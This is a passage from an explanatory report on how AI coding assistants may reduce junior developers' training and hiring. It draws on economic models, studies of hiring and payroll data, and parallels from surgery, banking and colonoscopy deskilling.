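Here g is growth before automation, a is the share of novices' tasks that machines take over, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and T is the number of years in each career stage. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20.

If machines take over 5% of entry-level tasks, a × x^(1/θ) is 0.05 × 0.4225, or about 0.021, and by the formula annual growth falls by 0.05 percentage points. If they take over 30%, it falls by 0.35 points, from 2% to about 1.65%.

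The gains from automation come before the losses. Ide combines these losses with other economists' forecasts of a one-off rise in productivity, 0.71% in the 5% case and 7% in the 30% case. In one version of the paper, which phases the losses in from year ten, output stays above what it would have been without AI for about 29 years in the first case and 35 in the second. After 50 years, it is 1.2% below that level in the first case and 5% below in the second. In a version dated September 2025, the gains disappear sooner, within 15 and 20 years. In both versions, most of the managers who choose to automate will have retired before the losses outweigh the gains.

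### How much weight the growth estimate can bear

Ide's calculation is more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size. Ide says it is neither a forecast nor a formal calibration, and its inputs are uncertain. For example, Ide gets the 65% by taking the midpoint of two estimates of how much growth comes from ideas that cross borders, then doubling it on the assumption that ideas spreading within a country matter just as much. With 30% of tasks automated, the loss ranges from 0.04 to 0.54 points a year across the alternative values Ide tries for x and θ.

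The formula also assumes that the supply of new ideas stays fixed, which is hard to defend if AI speeds up research. With Ide's baseline values, a rise of about 22% in the capacity for new ideas (ν) would cancel the loss when 30% of tasks are automated, and a rise of under 4% would cancel it when 5% are. But those shares come from 2024 forecasts for the whole economy, and in software, agents can probably already do more than 30% of what newcomers used to do.

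The model also doesn't describe a software career very well. It assumes 20 years in each role, whereas a developer may be a junior for two years and a senior for thirty. The calculation also leaves out learning from peers, though developers learn from each other as well as from open-source code and the assistants themselves.

A later version of Ide's paper is also more cautious about the direction of the effect, because automation may free the best experts to take on more juniors. That doesn't happen if the machines are barely better than novices, or if the work people still do limits how much the experts can take on. The heavier review load at the firm in He's paper suggests that AI doesn't always give senior developers time for more juniors.

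The later version adds that automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm learning, and that a senior with fewer juniors may teach each of them better. Both qualifications could apply to software. Developers learn little from repeating routine configuration changes, and Russinovich and Hanselman want fewer juniors per senior.

### Why juniors might want less training

Firms may not be alone in underinvesting in training, because assistants can also make juniors less keen to take it. Juniors accept low pay and dull tasks partly because the skills they learn will benefit them later. Ide's 2025 paper also considers AI co-pilots, which experts can consult to make up for skills they lack. Co-pilots recover some of the output lost when people learn too little early in their careers, but a novice who expects to have one later has less reason to do the hard learning now.

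In another invented example, suppose a well-trained senior earns $60,000 a year more than a badly trained one. If a co-pilot raises the badly trained senior's pay by $40,000 and the well-trained one's by $5,000, the pay gap between them falls to $25,000. A junior could reasonably decide that 18 months of coding by hand isn't worth it, even if the firm offers to pay.

This argument depends on the co-pilot helping weaker developers more than stronger ones. The early customer-support trial found that pattern, but the 2026 evidence from software mostly doesn't. If AI multiplies a developer's existing skill, the reward for training grows, and ambitious juniors should want more training. But juniors can misjudge the reward or prefer the easier tool today, as several of the students who built games with an agent did. Ide's later version leaves co-pilots as a possible topic for further work. It distinguishes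 AI that helps people perform without a skill from AI that helps them acquire it, and only the first weakens the incentive to learn.

### Training bonds

A firm can try to make juniors stay after their training, or make them pay if they leave. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after their training. A training bond has a similar effect, because a junior who leaves early has to repay part of the cost of training.

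In the $12,000 example, a bond that started at $12,000 and fell by $1,000 for each month the junior stayed would fully protect the firm and expire after a year. A rival that wanted to hire the junior could pay off the balance, so the employer that gained from the training would also pay for it.

A junior without savings can't pay off a bond either, and may be stuck in a bad job as a result. A firm that teaches badly and drives its juniors away still collects the money, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it passed on any tacit knowledge. A firm would also struggle to persuade a candidate to owe $12,000 because it had withheld a tool. A bond makes more sense for a programme with a named preceptor and protected hours, where the junior can see what they are getting.

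### Subsidies and shared schemes

Governments could subsidise the training instead. Garicano's essay cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. A much smaller payment might be enough. In the invented example, a firm with a 40% chance of keeping the junior needs only $2,400 to break even, and society gains $12,000.

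But a government can't see each firm's chance of keeping its juniors. It would also pay firms that would have trained them anyway, and some might hire juniors mainly for the refund. Certification is also difficult, because the knowledge that most needs passing on is the hardest to test. In the later version of the paper, Ide favours subsidies tied to places where juniors work with highly skilled mentors, because the number of junior jobs can hold steady while the teaching gets worse.

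Ide also mentions taxes or limits on tools that automate entry-level work. These look close to unworkable for coding agents. The same agent can fix a junior's bug and help a senior with a migration, and a tax office could not tell which use had replaced work that a junior would have learned from.

Loans would help juniors who can't afford to take low pay while they learn. But they wouldn't give anyone a reason to consider the benefit to later generations, so on Ide's argument there would still be too little training. Competing firms could also share the cost of training through an industry consortium, as Garicano suggests. This would address poaching directly, because the group would still benefit from a junior's training if they moved to another member. Firms outside the consortium could still hire its juniors, so it would probably work best where a few large employers hire most developers.

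### Practice before the first job

Rayo and Garicano both want universities to bring students past the floor before a firm hires them. Rayo would focus on general principles that help people direct AI and judge its work. Garicano proposes more practical subjects, including diagnosing models' errors, version control and knowledge of a particular industry.

In their model, better education wouldn't change the expertise leverage ratio, because it affects neither what a fully trained developer produces nor what it takes to outperform AI. It would spare the firm the cost of training a newcomer until they are useful, which it can no longer recover through routine work. But the skill needed to outperform AI may rise while a student is still studying, and a university can't teach how a particular shop handles vouchers.

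AI could make some of this practice cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "missing junior loop", in which automation removes the routine work that used to produce new experts. It predicts that people will pay to practise in simulations, which AI can generate and tailor to each learner, instead of learning on the job while they earn. Simulated codebases with hidden faults could let a junior practise debugging fifty times in the time it takes to encounter three faults at work.

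A reader commenting on Garicano's essay objects that the skills that are easy to define and mark are the easiest to train, but also the ones AI is best at replacing. Simulations are therefore likely to be most useful for teaching juniors to spot faults that pass every test because the requirement itself is wrong, but such faults are harder to generate and mark.

Universities can at least provide this practice more cheaply than employers can. Teaching a debugging course without AI assistants doesn't delay a release, and a university doesn't lose its investment when a student goes to work for somebody else.

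## Whether junior hiring and entry-level work are shrinking

Practice at university helps only if an employer then hires the graduate. A graduate who never gets a first job misses far more learning than one who relies on an AI assistant at work, so a fall in junior hiring could harm the profession more than a poor policy on whether junior developers may use assistants.

American payroll data show a large fall in the number of young software developers since late 2022. Economists disagree mainly about how much of the fall AI caused, because interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time.

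### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Firms choose when to buy AI tools, which makes the effect on hiring hard to measure. An expanding firm may buy an assistant early and also recruit heavily, while a firm in trouble may buy one to save money. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoided this problem by using a date that firms had not chosen with AI in mind. Raymond, of MIT, also worked on the early customer-support trial, and Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

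Large firms that keep their code on GitHub review their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule. Their legal, security and purchasing staff already meet for the review, which makes it a convenient time to consider a new product. Firms had set these dates before GitHub began selling the business version of Copilot in January 2023, so the timing had little to do with their plans for AI or hiring. The researchers could therefore compare firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs.

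They followed 5,414 firms based in the Americas and Europe, which employ 38% of American programmers. The average firm had about 8,300 employees. The hiring records run to June 2025 and come from Revelio Labs, which compiles them mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting. They were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff a month, meaning people who build, test, run, secure or support software. Most firms would have made the same decision about Copilot with or without a review, so this 7.6% is an average that includes many firms the review didn't affect. To estimate the effect of Copilot itself, the researchers divide the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. Using logarithms for the change in hiring, the monthly calculation is

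−0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41

which is a fall of about 34%. The same method applied to quarterly data gives the study's headline result, a 29% fall in technical hiring. An average firm would make about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55.

The 7.6% estimate is statistically significant, but the 29% estimate is much less certain, with a plausible range from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%. The study is therefore good evidence that hiring fell after the reviews, but weaker evidence of how much Copilot reduced hiring at the firms that adopted it.

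The method also assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. That would be wrong if, for example, firms set their recruitment budgets at the same time. But reviews held before Copilot went on sale had no effect on hiring over the next two quarters. Firms hired as many accountants after a review as before, which makes a general hiring freeze unlikely. The fall in technical hiring appeared gradually, mostly in the third and fourth quarters after the review, as firms gave licences to more of their staff. Firms with early reviews tended to be larger, but allowing for different hiring trends by size and industry hardly changed the results.

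Firms did not lose more technical staff than before, through either layoffs or resignations. The study also found no detectable change in the total number of technical staff, which is consistent with the fall in hiring. The average firm had 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6% fewer would leave it with about 16 fewer people after a year, or 2% of its technical staff, which is too small a change for the study to detect. The researchers estimate that the gap would take about two years to show up clearly.

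Firms also advertised 14% fewer technical jobs, and the advertisements stayed up for about as long as before. This suggests that firms wanted fewer people, not that they struggled to find them.

### The jobs firms stopped filling

Raymond and Dillon count interns, trainees and early-career staff as junior. The junior software engineers in their data had graduated nearly five years earlier on average, so the group includes more than developers in their first two years of paid work.

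To measure how much coding each job involved, the researchers had Claude read job descriptions from LinkedIn profiles without seeing the job titles. Software engineering scored highest, with writing, testing, explaining or debugging code making up 47% of the described work. Design engineering, which mostly concerns hardware and products, scored lowest at 5%.

The fall in hiring was concentrated in junior, coding-heavy jobs. Adopting Copilot cut a firm's quarterly hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40%. The estimated fall for experienced software engineers was about 15%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The estimated effect on junior hiring was positive but imprecise in each of the four technical roles with the least coding, which include cybersecurity and systems engineering. The researchers calculate that the share of junior technical hires who start in coding-heavy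 roles fell from 72% to 52%. Computing graduates may still find technical jobs at these firms, but those jobs are less likely to teach them to program.

Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. New recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience than before and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. Firms hired 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside but filled no fewer posts with their own staff. They hired fewer junior engineers too, but the qualifications of those they hired did not change.

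In the early Copilot trials, less experienced developers gained at least as much output as their colleagues. If each junior works faster, a firm that needs a fixed amount of code can get it from fewer of them. Junior hiring rises only if the firm wants enough extra software to make up the difference.

During the study, Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Coding agents, which can do more of a junior's work, were not yet common in large firms, so the effect may be larger by late 2026. It may also be smaller, because some firms may have cut hiring expecting savings they didn't get. The study can't separate the effect of managers' expectations from the effect of the tool itself.

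Copilot also doesn't explain the whole slump. Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, coincidentally the same figure as the headline result. The researchers attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot. The low estimate applies the 7.6% effect to every firm, while the high one assumes that every adopter reacted as strongly as the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review.

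### Young developers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; revised in August) provides the best-known evidence on young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is being used to do. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

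Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

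The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including accountants and customer-service staff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a dashboard based on the same kind of payroll records, and in October 2026 it reported figures for software developers alone. Employment had fallen by more than 20% since November 2022 among developers aged 22 to 25, and had fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups. It had grown among older developers, including by more than 20% among those aged 41 to 49.

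Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs is still falling. In July 2026 it was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th month of contraction in a row, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*. Richardson reported a 4.3% fall for June, but one slightly better month is too little to suggest a recovery.

Age is only a rough guide to who is a junior developer. A 25-year-old may have worked as a programmer for four years, while someone who changes career at 35 is a junior but is counted here with experienced developers. But most people who start work as developers straight after university are in the youngest group, so a fall of this size almost certainly affects many of them.

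As in the Copilot study, the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or be laid off than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Occupations where people mostly use it to learn, or to check and improve their own work, showed no such decline among young workers. These comparisons are between whole occupations, which differ in many other ways, so they don't show whether a software firm would protect junior jobs by switching to guided access.

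### Interest rates and a general hiring freeze

Technical hiring at the firms in the Copilot study started to fall in March 2022, the same month the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that this timing suggests AI was not the cause. They also found that job postings for junior and senior staff fell together, as one would expect in a general slump. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further.

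A fall in job postings at every level can reduce employment among only the young. If a firm freezes all hiring and nobody leaves, its senior developers stay in their jobs, but its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new graduates replace them. After four years the firm has no developers aged 22 to 25, even if it has never used AI. Payroll figures by age would then look much like the current ones.

The Stanford researchers give two reasons to doubt that a hiring freeze or interest rates explain the gap between occupations with more and less exposure to AI. First, the same gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where a freeze should affect the two groups of occupations more equally. Second, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) reports that jobs with high AI exposure tend to be less sensitive to interest rates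 than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average both in occupations that are sensitive to rates and in those that aren't.

This answer is only partly convincing for software. The measure of rate sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss how higher rates affected software companies, many of which had expanded on cheap money from investors. A better argument is that the gap kept widening until at least mid-2026, even though rates had stabilised and then fallen.

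When the Stanford researchers allowed for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline for young workers in jobs exposed to AI became significant only in 2024. They accept that the earlier part of the decline was probably due at least partly to something other than AI. This timing fits the history of the tools reasonably well, since few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release. It also means that charts starting in November 2022 probably overstate AI's effect.

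### The pandemic, degrees and a second set of data

Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home and many others couldn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took young people's relative employment in the most exposed jobs below its level in 2018 and 2019, so the end of the pandemic boom can't explain them.

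Education is harder to control for. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18% to 9%. In another version of the sample, the gap falls from 19% to 6% and is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so removing the effect of education may also remove part of the effect of AI. The researchers treat the two estimates as a range, which seems fair.

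The gap is also much smaller in a national Census Bureau survey, at about 2% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13% in the payroll data. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at 21% and 23%. The payroll figures may therefore exaggerate the problem more for young workers in general than for young developers.

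Remote work may also explain the fall in junior hiring, because beginners are harder to teach at a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that it accounts for the fall in jobs that are exposed to AI. The Stanford researchers followed the same method as closely as their payroll data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a fall. Both findings may be right, but for different groups of people, because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings to identify junior workers by the seniority of their role, while the Stanford team used age.

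### Firms that adopt AI

Other researchers compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, and get conflicting results.

Using American résumés and job postings, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed (reported in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). The fall was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI. Raymond and Dillon found something similar for Copilot, but the firms in Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's study chose when to adopt AI.

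By contrast, Baird and colleagues (2026) found that firms that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. This may partly reflect which firms chose to adopt it. In Raymond and Dillon's data, early adopters were larger and were already hiring more people before Copilot went on sale. If a comparison doesn't fully account for this, growth that was already under way can be mistaken for an effect of Copilot.

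In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, but it was no larger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI than at firms that didn't. This is serious evidence against the simple explanation that AI is replacing juniors, since one would expect the firms that pushed AI hardest to cut back most. But encouragement is a loose measure of use, because developers often start using assistants before their employer has a policy. The comparison would also miss any fall caused by firms that stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they encourage staff to use it today.

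Studies of the whole American workforce have mostly found little effect of AI on employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, for instance, found almost no relationship between AI exposure and total employment. This is consistent with a fall in employment among the youngest workers. They make up less than a tenth of employees in the payroll sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

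### Three results from the same firms

Raymond and Dillon show how much the choice of comparison matters by applying two common designs to their own data, alongside the one based on contract reviews.

| What they compared | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Firms before and after they adopted Copilot | 5.1% lower | 1.8% higher |
| Eventual adopters with firms that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT | 10.1% lower | 6.7% higher |
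| Firms that had reached a contract review with firms still waiting | 7.6% lower | No detectable change |

With either of the first two designs, a researcher could use the hiring figure to report that AI destroys jobs, or the headcount figure to report that it creates them. Both figures largely reflect what happened before Copilot. Eventual adopters recruited heavily in 2021. By 2023 their hiring had slowed, but their headcount was still high because most of those recruits had stayed.

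The contract reviews avoid this problem because firms with early and late reviews had similar hiring histories. The result still applies only to large, established firms that adopted Copilot because a review made it easier. A start-up may respond to cheaper software by building more of it and hiring more people. Graduates whom large firms turn away may find programming jobs at smaller ones. Any national fall in junior jobs could therefore be smaller than the fall at these firms. It could also be larger if the adopters take business from competitors that would have hired.

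Studies that compare occupations have a different weakness, because anything else that hurt office jobs after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. The contract-review study is the best evidence on whether coding assistants reduced junior hiring, and the payroll data are the best evidence on how many young developers have jobs. Together they suggest that AI is one of several causes of a real decline, and probably not the main one in its first two years.

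IBM, by contrast, plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, which shows that a large technology company can expect to use AI heavily and still want more beginners. The plan is weak evidence about the wider market because it comes from one company, tripling a small intake may not add many jobs, and IBM's entry-level hiring covers more than software developers. The number of developers IBM actually hires, and the work it gives them, will matter more to graduates and rival employers.

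### How juniors' tasks pass to seniors

A firm can stop needing juniors without anyone deciding to replace them. Raymond and Dillon use a simple identity to separate the possible causes. The number of people a firm needs in a group, such as junior software engineers, is

L = m × T ÷ a

T is the firm's total software work, m is the share it gives to that group, and a is how much each person in the group gets done.

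Suppose a firm has 100 tasks a month and gives 40% of them to juniors, who finish four each. It needs ten juniors. If an assistant lets each junior finish five, it needs eight. If seniors with their own assistants then keep a quarter of the tasks they used to hand down, the juniors' share falls to 30% and the firm needs six. But if cheaper development leads the firm to take on half as much work again, it needs nine. (These numbers are invented.)

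The researchers can see only how many people firms hire, so they can't measure these changes separately. They can rule out a change in the firm's total work as the reason for the difference between juniors and seniors, because it would affect both groups in the same proportion. The difference has to come from how much faster each group works or from who gets which tasks.

Yu and Moon's 14 interviews in South Korea suggest that some senior developers with AI tools now keep routine work they used to give to juniors, though not at every company. Job advertisements offer some support on a larger scale. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that employers increasingly leave tasks that AI can do out of junior postings, although an employer can rewrite an advertisement without changing the job.

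A firm can easily miss this kind of change, because the senior who fixes the delivery bug with an agent isn't making a hiring decision. But when a manager later asks whether the team needs another junior, there may be little work left to justify one. Managers who want to keep hiring juniors would have to reserve tasks for them before then, as one team in Yu and Moon's study does.

The fall in junior hiring also complicates the choice of access policy. Firms that bought Copilot generally gave it to most of their technical staff, so the 40% fall happened mainly where juniors could presumably use it too, and open access did not prevent it. Withholding the assistant might reduce junior hiring further, since a junior working without AI compares even less well with a senior who has an agent. This is only a plausible guess, because no study has compared hiring at firms with different access policies.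 But an employer that adopts a competence-first policy should probably commit to a specific number of junior posts at the same time.

### From this year's intake to future seniors

Juniors take about five years to become seniors, so a fall in junior hiring gives some warning of a shortage of seniors. At first, that shortage would be much smaller than the 40% fall in hiring. Suppose each year's intake is normally the same size and developers spend 25 years as seniors. If three consecutive intakes are 40% smaller, the profession eventually has about 5% fewer seniors than it otherwise would (3 × 0.4 ÷ 25). If hiring stays 40% lower permanently, the number of seniors slowly falls by 40% too.

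The shortage would also be uneven. Five years after the small intakes, a firm would still have most of its senior developers but too few people with five to eight years' experience. People at that level often do much of the daily code review and have time for newcomers' questions, so a firm might have enough architects but nobody to teach its next juniors.

Several things could make the gap smaller. Small firms may take on some of the graduates whom large ones reject. Junior hiring at adopting firms may have shifted towards systems and infrastructure work, and some of those recruits could move into programming later. Firms that run short of seniors may start hiring juniors again, although those juniors would still need years to learn. The need for seniors may also shrink if agents take over more of their work. The hiring figures don't help assess these possibilities because they measure current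 demand for staff.

Firms already seem to want more experience from new hires while training fewer beginners. This works for any one firm as long as enough others keep hiring juniors. Payroll data won't show a problem until experienced candidates start to run out, when it will be too late to fix quickly.

Hiring figures also don't measure what juniors learn once they have a job. The payroll records don't distinguish a junior who spends two years passing messages between a reviewer and an agent from one who spends them with a preceptor. A firm that hired half as many juniors but taught them well could end up with more capable seniors than a firm that kept its intake and stopped teaching. Employers therefore need to track what juniors can do after a year or two as well as how many they hire, though at present only the number hired is easy to count.

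## What other professions show

Surgeons faced a version of this problem before software firms did. *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) reports that surgeons had by then been using robots for over a decade, and that more than a third of American hospitals had at least one. Beane watched hundreds of operations at five hospitals over two years, interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others, and found that most trainees got too little practice to learn robotic surgery well.

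### When the surgeon no longer needs a second pair of hands

In traditional open surgery, a senior surgeon can't do most of the work alone. A resident, or surgeon in training, operates alongside them and takes on harder parts of the operation as the resident's skills improve. Surgeons call this "see one, do one, teach one". It is a very pure form of apprenticeship, and it worked because the surgeon needed the resident's help.

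In robotic surgery, the resident's help is optional because the surgeon controls all four of the robot's arms from a console about 15 feet from the patient. The resident stands at the bedside removing smoke and fluid, or sits at a second console waiting for a turn. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident called Kristen who will be lucky to operate for 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. Her supervisor knows she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. If she slips up, he can take back control by tapping a screen. Beane told his university, UC Santa Barbara, that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

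A senior developer makes much the same choice when they give the delivery bug to an agent instead of a junior. The surgeon has a better reason, because a slow operation keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer. But a surgical robot isn't AI, and a person controls its arms throughout. Beane's study therefore shows what can happen when experts stop needing trainees' help, but it doesn't show whether trainees learn less when they use a tool themselves.

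The robots also record how much each person does. Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, analysed 59 lung operations at an American teaching hospital in 2022 and 2023. Senior trainees, in their sixth or seventh year after medical school, accounted for an average of 23% of the time that the instruments were in active use, and trainees in their first three years accounted for 2%. A senior trainee accounted for more than half of that time in only six of 42 operations. Four of the eight senior trainees were visiting from another specialty, which probably lowered the group's figures.

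Operations in which trainees did more didn't take significantly longer or cost significantly more, though patients lost slightly more blood. The surgeons may therefore have overestimated how much trainees would slow them down. But the sample was small, and surgeons presumably handed over the parts they expected to go well.

The robot probably isn't the only cause either. Guo and colleagues cite records from American veterans' hospitals in which residents were the main surgeon in 3.7% of chest operations in 2004, before robots became common in that field, and in 0.5% by 2019.

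### Shadow learning and what it cost

A few residents became good at robotic surgery anyway, using methods that went against the profession's norms and that they mostly kept quiet about. Beane calls these methods "shadow learning", and his 2018 paper on the fieldwork is titled *Shadow Learning*. Some residents concentrated on robotics while still in medical school, at the expense of their general training. Others spent long hours practising on simulators and watching recorded operations on YouTube, although their profession valued learning in real procedures.

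Many also looked for difficult work with little supervision. Residents in urology, the specialty with the most robotic experience, would move temporarily to departments whose senior surgeons knew less about the robot. Those surgeons were less able to spot mistakes and more willing to let the residents operate, and sometimes asked them for advice. The residents got the practice they needed by operating on patients under less expert supervision.

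Other residents suffered from this too. Senior surgeons gave more console time to residents who had shown they could operate well, which left less for everyone else. The successful residents became narrow specialists, though most were heading for jobs that needed general skills. Those who had barely practised still qualified to perform robotic surgery. Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes an operation in Kristen's first independent job that should have taken three hours but took seven. The patient lost about ten times as much blood as they would have with her former supervisor.

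Software teams could easily repeat the pattern seen with console time. A manager with only a few interesting bugs to hand out will tend to give them to the junior who already debugs well. Juniors may also hide how they learn, using an assistant secretly under a competence-first policy or practising coding by hand in the evenings at a company with a usage quota. Either way, the manager would see some juniors improving without knowing why, and so couldn't help the others do the same.

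Better equipment helps only partly. With two consoles, a surgeon can easily hand over control and take it back. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* cites a study in which gynaecology trainees performed significantly more steps of an operation with two consoles than with one. But Kristen and the trainees in the lung operations mostly watched, even though they had a second console. Similarly, a senior developer and a junior can easily share a screen and an agent, but the senior may still make all the decisions.

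Investment banking may be a closer match to software development. Beane describes research by Callen Anthony of New York University on a bank that used software to help value companies. Junior analysts pulled reports from the software and passed them to senior partners to interpret. This saved the partners time, but the juniors no longer saw how anyone reached a valuation.

One group ignored the new arrangement, and its juniors and partners did the analysis together. The work took longer and contained some mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. They also discovered that programs the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. This is a single group, and nobody measured the analysts' skill, but the discovery was immediately useful to the bank. A junior who only passes messages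 between a reviewer and an agent is unlikely to make such a discovery.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The surgical trainees never got the practice, but a study of colonoscopy in Poland tested whether experienced doctors can lose a skill they already have, which is called deskilling. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

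*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

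The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so the result can't show whether a trainee who starts with AI ever learns to find adenomas unaided. It is more relevant to the senior developers who will review juniors' code.

The fall also has several possible explanations besides AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they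 find. She also thinks it's unclear whether the clinics randomly assigned all the later patients to days with or without AI.

The study also calls for caution because, even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the clinics had it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that part of the fall when the AI was off came from changes in the patients or the workload. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

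Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single Japanese centre, found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after half of the examination rooms had AI installed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted polyps (growths) of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

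| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Their detection rate after the AI was removed looks higher than at the start, but the difference nearly disappears once the analysis allows for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who did most of the final examinations had found more polyps from the start. The AI seems to have improved the less experienced doctors' performance without teaching them much or doing lasting harm. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. All seven had also already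 done at least 100 colonoscopies, so they weren't complete beginners.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the Polish ones because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Polish doctors may have become used to its help and looked less carefully when it was off. If so, they had mainly lost a habit of attention, which can return quickly. A senior developer who works badly on a day when the agent is down may likewise recover within weeks, but a junior who never learned to trace a fault would still have to learn how.

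### Practice with the tool switched off

Some doctors want rules to protect unaided skill. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, whose first key recommendation is to ensure that doctors are competent in standard procedures. That is close to a competence-first policy, and many American trainees seem to agree with it. In the survey reported in *Training future endoscopists*, nearly 82% wanted every training programme to offer hands-on experience with AI, but most thought it should start in the second year or later.

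In a letter responding to the Polish study under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that experienced doctors as well as trainees regularly practise with the AI off. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. These proposals are sensible but not yet tested. Mori said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

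A milder rule is to have trainees commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* suggests this for identifying the type of polyp found. McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI* recommends it for office work, with a manager discussing the differences between the two answers afterwards.

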